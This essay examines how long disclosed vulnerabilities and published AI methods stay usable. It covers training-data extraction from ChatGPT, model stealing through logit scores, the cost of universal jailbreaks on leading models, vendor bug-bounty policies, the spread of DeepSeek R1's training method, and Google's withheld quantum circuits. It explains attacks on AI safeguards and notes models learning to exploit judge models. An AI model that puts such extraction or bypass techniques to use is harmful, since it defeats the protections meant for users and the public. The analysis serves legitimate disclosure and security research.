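In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made the model then behind ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, which can include private information. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200 in fees, and the attack made the model produce memorised text 150 times as often as in normal use. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and gave the company 90 days before publishing. The attack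 did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

When reporters at 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request. That exact attack apparently no longer worked for any user, whereas an ordinary bug remains exploitable on machines that haven't been patched. In this respect the finding expired faster than the Apache flaw.

The underlying weakness remained. According to Security Affairs, the researchers pointed out that OpenAI had blocked the exploit without fixing the vulnerability in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), a later paper by many of the same researchers, presents two new attacks that again recovered thousands of training examples.

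The 2023 paper also covers models whose weights anyone can download. Nasr and colleagues needed no new attack for these and used a method from 2021. Its inventors had confirmed only about 600 memorised sequences because they had to search the web for each one by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked automatically against the full training data and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorised strings in each of nine open models. The two counts use different models, budgets and units, so their ratio means little, but the old method was clearly more effective than its inventors could tell. No company can change the copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

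Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how an outsider can recover part of a secret model. Before writing each word, a language model computes a score for each of the perhaps 100,000 entries in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying a much shorter internal list of *h* numbers by a large table, the model's last layer. The scores can therefore vary in at most *h* independent ways, so an outsider who collects enough sets of them can work out both *h*, which is a clue to the model's size, and the table, apart from an ambiguity that nobody can remove. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered this table for two of OpenAI's older models. They also found *h* for a newer model but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

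Any model with a short internal list and a large vocabulary has this property, and most models are built this way. But an outsider can exploit it only if the company's interface reveals enough about the scores. The researchers warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper came out. The changes also affected developers who used the same options for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues propose a milder restriction, forbidding requests that combine two of the options, which would preserve more of these uses but make the attack only about ten times more expensive. They also expect that hiding the scores completely will be difficult in the long run, since other settings can leak them.

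A long embargo would have been hard to sustain for either finding, because other people were close to the same discovery. Independent researchers noticed the behaviour behind the ChatGPT attack within a month, without realising that the output was training data, and another team found the flaw in the interfaces at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues. A long embargo was also unnecessary, because the companies could block the attacks without waiting for their users to act.

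### How much it costs to get past AI safeguards

AI companies try to stop their models from helping with tasks such as building biological weapons. They train the models to refuse, and often add separate programs that monitor requests and answers. People who test these safeguards look for a general bypass, or universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A bypass resembles a single flaw if it works on only one model, but it is more like a technique if the same idea works on many.

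The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that the institute found a general bypass in every system whose safeguards it tested. For one leading system, the institute's experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new technique.

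In the ten-minute case, a published attack still worked on a leading model. In the seven-hour case, published attacks apparently no longer worked because the developer had defended against them, but the experts could still break the system by coming up with something new.

The 40-fold figure compares two systems on one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. It measures how long skilled people needed, not how dangerous the material they obtained was. It also doesn't show that safeguards improve automatically as models do. The AI Security Institute compared models and found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance to how much effort companies put into defence. Progress was much slower for subjects other than biology, and for models with open weights, whose users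 can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring.

The research non-profit FAR.AI has measured how much it costs to break AI models with known bypass methods. Its toolkit, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), combines these methods automatically and runs them against different models under the same conditions. FAR.AI counts a bypass as general if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Grok 4.5, made by the AI company xAI, was the weakest of the four models tested. Finding a bypass that was general in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a general bypass for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one,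 if one exists.

This result is compatible with the AI Security Institute's success in breaking everything it tried, because the institute tested earlier models and its experts could invent new attacks, while the toolkit recombines old ones. FAR.AI says that skilled attackers would do better, and that on some models expertise increased the number of general bypasses about tenfold. Its result for the two strongest models means that a large set of known techniques no longer works on them at low cost, though an expert with a new idea might still succeed.

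FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that defences against each class are already public and in use at other companies. If that is right, the two weaker models remained vulnerable because their makers had not adopted the defences, much as owners of old Apache servers had not installed the patch. FAR.AI has an interest in this claim because it promotes a minimum standard for safeguards based on these defences, but the two models that withstood the tests are evidence for it.

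Someone who wants instructions for an attack can go to whichever capable model is easiest to bypass, so a strong defence at one company protects the public only to the extent that other companies' defences are also strong. As a way to get dangerous information, a bypass technique expires only when every model that could give useful help resists it, including the open-weight ones that nobody can update.

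### Flaws that vendors do not treat as flaws

Companies' rules for accepting reports reflect some of these differences. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) analysed how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. More than a third offered no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Nearly all the companies that did mention them accepted reports that resemble ordinary software bugs. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction, the kind of attack that Carlini and colleagues carried out. But only three of the eleven that mentioned bypasses of safeguards treated them as qualifying vulnerabilities.

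The study takes its title from Google, which says that abuse risks are often inherent to a product's features and directs reports about them to a separate channel. It also says that fully preventing bypasses may be infeasible, and that they affect only the session of the person who carries them out. OpenAI says that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". A lock maker might have said something similar about master keys. A model that answers questions in ordinary language has to accept an unlimited variety of wordings, and its maker can't remove that feature to stop the abuse.

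Whether companies accept a report depends on more than whether they can fix the problem. Piao and colleagues found only two that said they excluded a type of report because a patch was impossible. More said that the behaviour was expected or had no demonstrable effect on security. Google's remark about the user's own session is a similar reason. It makes sense if the aim is to protect other customers' accounts, but much less if the worry is what the user will do with the answer.

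A technique that works on many products also poses a problem because no single company is responsible for it. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported one weakness to several makers of commercial language software, most of whom did not fix it at the time. With the Apache flaw, there was one project to notify, and it had a patch ready within days.

### Defences for a whole class

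Published techniques do lose some of their effectiveness, but not in the way bugs do. Someone has to design a defence against the whole class of attacks, the makers of many products have to adopt it, and their users have to upgrade. Compiler and operating-system developers took years to make memory corruption difficult, and attackers found ways round each step. The successor to SHA-1 was ready before the attack, but the change was still incomplete sixteen years later. Lock owners had to pay for new locks. People who were never at much risk often pay the most, because they have to replace a working system too.

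Defences for hosted AI models may spread faster, because a company can add a monitoring program for all its users on the same day. FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards in its test to more than a year of steady investment, a short time compared with the history of SHA-1. But safeguards that are too broad also block some legitimate requests. The AI Security Institute notes that subjects with few harmless uses are therefore easier to defend. A monitor that works well for biological weapons might block many more legitimate questions about computer security, where defenders and attackers need to know many of the same things.

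A training method such as LoRA has no target that anyone could strengthen, so the table lists it as a separate kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | Who can fix it | How the fix spreads | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flaw, such as the Apache flaw of 2021 | The maker of the software | Each owner installs the patch, most of them within weeks or months | Machines that nobody patches, and the technique behind the exploit |
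| Flaw in one hosted model, such as the ChatGPT flaw of 2023 | The company that runs the model | One change protects all users at once | The underlying weakness, which a new attack may reach |
| Attack technique, such as SHA-1 collisions or the master-key attack | No one alone; designers, standards bodies and the makers of every affected product | Makers adopt a defence and owners replace old systems, over years | Old and undefended systems, and costlier versions of the attack |
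| Lasting ability to build something, such as a training method | Nobody, because it has no target to repair | There is no fix to spread | The whole ability, for harmful and beneficial uses |

One paper can contain findings with different lifetimes. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days, which was long enough for the company to block the attack on ChatGPT. They also sent their results to the developers of the open models, who could take more care with the next model. But waiting longer would not have fixed the copies already in circulation.

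## Do published AI training methods stay usable and improve?

Copies of open models already in circulation keep their weaknesses and every ability that the developers trained into them. Developers can also publish a training method in a paper without releasing weights, but readers may still need money, computing power and skill to use it.

### What a publication passes on

Readers of any publication learn at least that something works. Competitors who know a result is possible can justify spending money to reach it, even if they don't know how the first team did it. A paper usually also explains the idea behind the result, and often gives a recipe that covers the order of the steps, the settings and the mistakes to avoid. If the code is published, readers don't have to write the program themselves, and if the weights are published, they don't have to train the model.

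DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that reasons step by step, on 20 January 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), anyone could use and build on the weights under the MIT licence. DeepSeek also described the training in more detail than usual, but did not release the training data.

DeepSeek could retract the paper and delete its web pages, but readers would still know what they had learned. R1's weights are ordinary files, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That number probably includes many repeat downloads, but a single surviving copy is enough to make more. A downloaded model runs without contacting DeepSeek, so the company can't switch it off or make anyone install a safer version. Removing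 R1 from the main download sites would make it harder to find and might put off casual users, but it would not affect private copies.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, warns that users can get past R1's refusals and obtain dangerous plans, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that further fine-tuning can weaken the safety protections of any public model.

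### The method behind R1

DeepSeek first used its method to train R1-Zero, a simpler version of R1. It gave a general language model, V3-Base, problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded correct answers, and nobody showed the model how to reason. Training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning.

For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 answers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

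*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

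Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, needs a second model to estimate the expected reward. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to make R1. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

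DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model and the much larger cost of the base model, which DeepSeek reported as $5.6 million for 2.8 million hours of chip time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to estimate about 2.5 million hours, so DeepSeek's reported time is plausible.

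### What other people did with it

Outsiders had the method working within days of R1's release. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published code for *TinyZero*, a small reproduction of R1-Zero that they date to 24 January, four days after the release. They said the experiment cost $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. Their model, which had 3 billion weights, learned to search for solutions and check its own work in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

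With TinyZero, Pan and colleagues reproduced the effect in one arithmetic game, which is far from reproducing R1. The project was also cheap because they started from a free base model that another company had paid to train. But they needed no help from DeepSeek, and other people now have copies of the code, so it would still be available if the original were deleted.

A published training method can also be less useful than it looks if its developers relied on something they didn't mention. In January 2025, press reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure whether it had. But based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1, he thought the method probably worked without those outputs.

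Follow-up work soon addressed R1's tendency to reason at length about simple questions, a weakness DeepSeek had itself pointed out. By June 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cited at least six methods for shortening or controlling a model's reasoning, along with new training systems and variants of the algorithm. These citations show how much work was being done but not how well the methods performed, and some of the work may have started before R1 appeared. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the year's reinforcement-learning work on language models in some way.

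Researchers were still using the released weights in November 2026. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes an experiment with the smallest model in the R1 family, which has 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek had made this model by fine-tuning another company's small model on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by an intermediate version of R1. This way of passing on an ability is called *distillation*. The researchers left the R1 model unchanged and trained a second small model to write summaries for it. The mathematics version took 8.1 hours of chip time, or about $16 at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed.

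### How researchers measure improvement

Researchers estimate how fast AI training improves in general by measuring *algorithmic efficiency*, since the history of one method can't show this. They compare how much computing developers need at different times to train a model to the same performance. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). That is a factor of more than forty, or a halving about every 15 months.

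Language models are harder to compare over time because most tests become too easy for them within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They can then compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests.

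They relate a model's capability *C* to the computing *F* used to train it:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more computing, and *b* is the quality of everything else, such as the algorithm and the data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of *e* to the power of Δ*b*/*k*. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

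The plausible range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Small errors in *k* change the estimate a lot because *k* is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The central estimate rises to about 9 if it is based on the models with the best *b* at each date instead of the most capable ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, arrived at much higher numbers. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly later developers match an existing result. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier model. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year in the computing needed, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate,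 which also draws on other studies, is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because such models benefit from computing used on an earlier model, while MIRI includes them. Including them makes sense if the question is who can obtain an ability after publication, because people who want the ability will use whatever help they can get.

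The method of averaging matters as well. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried almost the same direct calculation as MIRI and got a median of about 10, close to MIRI's 16. The figure of 60 depends heavily on a few capability levels where the computing needed fell extremely fast, in one case by a factor of 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computing had distorted the results. Leaving them out lowered the average from 57 to 44 but did not change the median, and the critic withdrew the point.

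The critic still thought the estimates too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer, which a measure of training cost doesn't capture. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year, compared with the 20-fold forecast in the analysis. The median therefore seems a better guide than the 60 in the title.

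### The price of running a model

A model that takes less computing to train can cost more to run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares a Qwen model with a model released seven and a half months earlier. The Qwen model took about a tenth of the training computing and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by measuring what it costs to run a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score in science or mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and sparser data for programming suggest a similar rate. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and from companies accepting lower profits. To remove these effects, the team looked only at open-weight models, which many competing companies can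 offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same team's estimate as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

The price fell fastest for the hardest abilities. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a score in the highest range dropped 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. The price of an ability that only the best models have today may therefore fall faster than the average.

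These rates don't measure the effect of publication alone, because they also include improvements that companies kept secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also argues that most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms. A reader of DeepSeek's paper gets the algorithm but not the data, although using the released weights provides much of the data's benefit.

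### Three years of falling costs

Suppose a company publishes its recipe for a model like R1 but keeps the weights private. By DeepSeek's figures, the computing needed to train the base model and add the reasoning costs about $5.9 million. If chip prices stay the same and only algorithmic efficiency improves, by a factor of 6 or 20 a year, the cost of matching the model falls by the same factor each year.

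| Years after publication | Cost at 6-fold a year | Cost at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,900,000 | $5,900,000 |
| 1 | $983,000 | $295,000 |
| 2 | $164,000 | $14,750 |
| 3 | $27,000 | $740 |

After three years the two costs differ by a factor of 37, but for a group with a fixed budget, the choice of rate changes when it can afford the training by only some months. A group with $100,000 could afford it after about 27 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. Each fall in cost also brings poorer groups into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, as long as they have the skill to follow the published method.

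The example assumes that the rates hold for three years, which nobody can guarantee, and it leaves out salaries and failed attempts, whose costs may not fall as fast. Still, getting the same result from a published method costs less after three years, whereas a disclosed bug becomes less useful to an attacker over that time because fewer machines remain vulnerable.

### Better methods, scarce computing and missing data

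Developers replace their methods often. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024 and used it instead of PPO, and other researchers had proposed variants by the middle of 2025. The old methods still work, though, and anyone who wants a harmful ability can switch to a new one that needs less computing power. Replacement therefore has less effect on who can get that ability than on how much blame or credit the original publication deserves. The old paper makes little difference from then on if others would have invented the new method anyway, but it still contributes to what people can do if they built the new method on the old one, as DeepSeek's researchers built GRPO on PPO.

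Some methods are useful only to people with a lot of computing. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 specialised chips. University of Chicago researchers reviewed earlier advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. A small group that reads about such a method may gain nothing from it at first. This protection weakens as costs fall, and it largely disappears when somebody releases the weights. It returns with each new generation of models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced ones was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

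Missing data is a fairly weak barrier to using a method like DeepSeek's, because the model writes its own reasoning and needs only problems with known answers. Pan and colleagues could make their problems from an arithmetic game. The need to check answers reliably is a more serious limit. DeepSeek found this hard for tasks such as writing, where another model has to judge the answers. The model in training can learn to get higher scores from the judging model without doing the task any better.

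A program can check a sum or run a piece of code in seconds, but it can't test whether a laboratory procedure works. The recipe is therefore probably easier to apply to hacking than to biological weapons. But many written questions in biology do have checkable answers. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on the graduate-level science test, compared with 59.1% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

### Unwritten know-how

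*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that a technology can be partly lost even if all its documents survive. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would disappear. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

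The history of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos supports their view. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

A later American experiment suggests that outsiders can recover some of the knowledge from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They produced a design but did not have to build the bomb, so the experiment provides little evidence about the skills of the people who machine and assemble the parts.

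AI training also depends on unwritten skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that large training runs are difficult to engineer, and that access to computing does not guarantee a powerful model. But AI developers can put far more of their skill into a form that others can copy. Someone with a bomb design still has to learn how to make the parts, whereas a computer carries out the steps in TinyZero's code for anyone who runs it. People who download R1 don't need to know how to train a model.

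Papers can also record unwritten know-how that helps other teams avoid some failed experiments. DeepSeek warns that one setting of its algorithm, which limits how much the model changes in each step, makes training unstable if it is too high and wastes information if it is too low. It also explains that it did not use a model to judge answers to reasoning problems because the model in training would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

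Code needs some upkeep because the programs it relies on change. If everyone abandoned a method for decades, a later reader might struggle to get it running. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies when a whole field stops work, but AI companies and universities are doing more reinforcement learning. For now, a lack of unwritten know-how mainly slows down newcomers who want to build the most advanced models. It does little to stop people from using a method that comes with working code, and almost nothing to stop them from using released weights.

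### Defenders with stronger models

An ability can remain available but matter less because defenders have a better one. For example, an old open model might be able to find a certain kind of bug. If software makers have already searched their code with a stronger model and fixed what it found, an attacker using the old model will find few unfixed bugs.

This is most plausible in computer security, where attackers and defenders can search the same code. Even there, defenders must also fix the bugs they find, and maintainers have not kept up with Anthropic's reports. The strongest models are also expensive to run, which is a problem for volunteers who maintain free software.

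Stronger models help defenders less against harms that happen outside computers, such as the telephone fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. If an old model helped someone grow a dangerous pathogen, defenders might use newer models to design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

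## How long can a withheld method stay secret?

For a method that never stops working, the counterfactual window depends almost entirely on *T*, the time until other people would have found and spread it. Nobody can know *T* in advance, and estimates based on past cases are probably too short, because historians can study only the secrets that came out.

### Google's withheld circuits

In March 2026, Google announced a method that would greatly reduce the computing resources a future quantum computer needs to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. It did not publish the method. This cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k* and adds up *k* copies of a known point *P* to get a point *Q*, which anyone may see. Computing *Q* from *k* is easy, but no ordinary computer can work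 back from *Q* to *k* in a reasonable time. A quantum computer could find *k* with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but no existing machine is large enough.

Researchers measure the memory such an attack needs in logical qubits, each made of hundreds of physical qubits that together correct errors. They measure the time mainly in Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) describe two circuits, or sequences of operations. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for a single attack needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as these circuits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer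 than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier requirement, could run their circuits in minutes.

Shor's algorithm has to add points 28 times in this design. If one addition takes *A* Toffoli gates, the total is about

28 × (*A* + 3 × 2¹⁶),

according to the French cryptographer André Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The second term pays for looking up coordinates in a table. Google's smaller circuit uses about 2.7 million gates for an addition, which gives about 81 million in all. Nearly all the cost therefore lies in adding two points, and this was the part that Google kept secret.

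Babbush and colleagues had previously published such designs in full, but this time they feared attackers could use the details. They still wanted to publish their estimate of the computing resources an attack needs, because people who overestimate them may put off changing their cryptography. They argued that this flaw qualifies for the long embargoes that coordinated disclosure already allows when flaws are hard to fix. They also needed to back up their estimate, because an unsupported claim could damage the public confidence on which a cryptocurrency's value depends. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say the company consulted the US government and urge other research teams to follow its example.

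### A proof that hides the method

Google backed up its estimate with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the sum, 5, along with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

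In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random test inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. It derived the test inputs from the circuit so that the designers couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all the tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. Rarer failures don't matter much, because Shor's algorithm tolerates them.

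Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits forged a proof with better numbers than Google's. The program did not check that every instruction in a circuit was valid, and certain invalid instructions made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let a circuit use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which erased the qubit's contents. Real quantum circuits can't do this because they have to be reversible. Trail of Bits used these two errors to produce a proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, when it really used almost six million Toffoli gates.

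Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected, but anyone who had relied on the proof had been trusting faulty code. Trail of Bits found the errors because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. Trail of Bits also argues that a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual disclosure, since defenders often need the technical details. This objection is weaker here because owners of cryptocurrency mainly need to know how soon an attack might be possible.

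### Two months later

By 1 June 2026, Schrottenloher's circuits were public. The smaller one needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates for a point addition, compared with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for Google's. Like earlier researchers, he published both the design and the code. He did not discuss the arguments for secrecy.

The Google team had already published the main clue. The part of point addition that uses the most computing resources is multiplying two numbers that are both in quantum memory. The team's paper on a more efficient way to do this came out in October 2025, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), a consultant's commentary. The paper was about a different quantum algorithm, but the same multiplication works in both.

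The technique changes how a quantum computer runs Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for division that repeatedly halves, swaps and adds numbers. Earlier designs ran the algorithm on one pair of numbers while updating a second pair that builds up the answer. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the algorithm on the first pair alone and records every choice it makes, then replays those choices on the second pair. This uses less memory and lets the circuit carry out the multiplication directly during the replay.

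Craig Gidney (2026), the Google researcher who devised the original circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney and his colleagues had not expected the secret to last the year, because anyone who read their earlier papers could work it out.

Gidney found the improvement about ten months before the announcement. Nobody outside the team published a match in that time, even though the clue had been in print for about five months. Schrottenloher's match came two months after the announcement, which suggests that the announcement helped, but Schrottenloher was already working on such circuits and might have found the improvement anyway.

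### What an announcement gives away

Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish openly, for three reasons. First, announcing that a secret method exists attracts attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing could easily increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. Second, people find a problem easier once they know that it has a solution. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, violent people can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney considers this a serious risk only once there is a quantum computer that could use them.

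Attention might shorten the time before someone else finds a withheld method by drawing more teams to the problem. Suppose *N* equally skilled teams work independently, and each has a small probability *p* of finding the method in any given month. The expected wait until one of them succeeds is about 1/(*Np*) months. If *p* is 1%, the wait is about 50 months with two teams and about five months with twenty. Most newcomers are less skilled than the specialists, so the actual effect of attention will be smaller.

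Google's paper also led to a public contest to build a better circuit. By 26 July, more than a hundred people had taken part, with AI agents doing much of the work. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, so lower scores were better. Google's circuit scores 2.99 billion, and the best entry scored 1.50 billion.

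The contest task was slightly easier than a full attack, because the contest circuit adds a point known in advance, while a full attack has to select the point during the quantum computation. A version of the circuit adapted to select the point scored about 1.96 billion, still a third lower than Google's. Participants could also improve their scores a little by changing irrelevant parts of a circuit until the test drew favourable inputs. Nobody has yet assembled and tested a complete attack from these circuits.

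The best entries built on the technique from the Google team's earlier paper, which Schrottenloher had adapted to point addition. People supplied much of the research insight, while AI agents were particularly good at making and testing many small changes. Long and colleagues point out that they had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the agents sped up the work. If the agents sped it up a lot, other methods may also stay secret for less time, at least where a program can quickly check whether an attempt works.

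### What the two months were worth

Nobody could have used the circuits in the spring of 2026, because no quantum computer was large enough to run them. Secrecy could therefore prevent an attack only if it lasted until someone built such a computer. Gidney puts the chance that someone will do so within years at more than 10% but less than 50%.

Owners of vulnerable systems can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break, but this takes years. Long and colleagues cite a draft from the US standards agency NIST that would discourage the older methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Google is aiming for 2029. Two months of secrecy covered less than 5% of the 45 months between Google's announcement and the end of that year.

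Some targets can't switch. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins are dormant, some because their owners have lost the keys. A new standard for future transactions doesn't protect those coins, so delaying publication of the circuits would only postpone the problem.

The two months that the circuits stayed secret are a poor guide to how long other secrets will last. The field is small, so few people were able to find the circuits, which should have made the secret last longer. But the clue was already in print, and Google had told everyone what to look for. An AI company that withholds a training method without announcing it gives rivals neither advantage, but it has many more rivals who might find the method.

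### A secret that lasted sixteen years

IBM kept an attack technique secret for far longer. In the early 1970s, its researchers designed a cipher that became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. By 1974 they knew how to break many ciphers with a technique now called differential cryptanalysis.

An attacker who uses it encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes. DES repeatedly mixes a message with bits of the secret key through an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕. The key drops out when the attacker compares two messages *a* and *b* at such a step:

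(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The cipher then replaces short strings of bits by looking them up in tables. These tables produce some differences more often than others. In one table, a particular input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of 32 cases, whereas an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these uneven frequencies to find the key.

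Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team designed the tables to resist the technique. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, which would have revealed the technique. IBM had discussed this with the National Security Agency (NSA), and the concern was that disclosure would weaken the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

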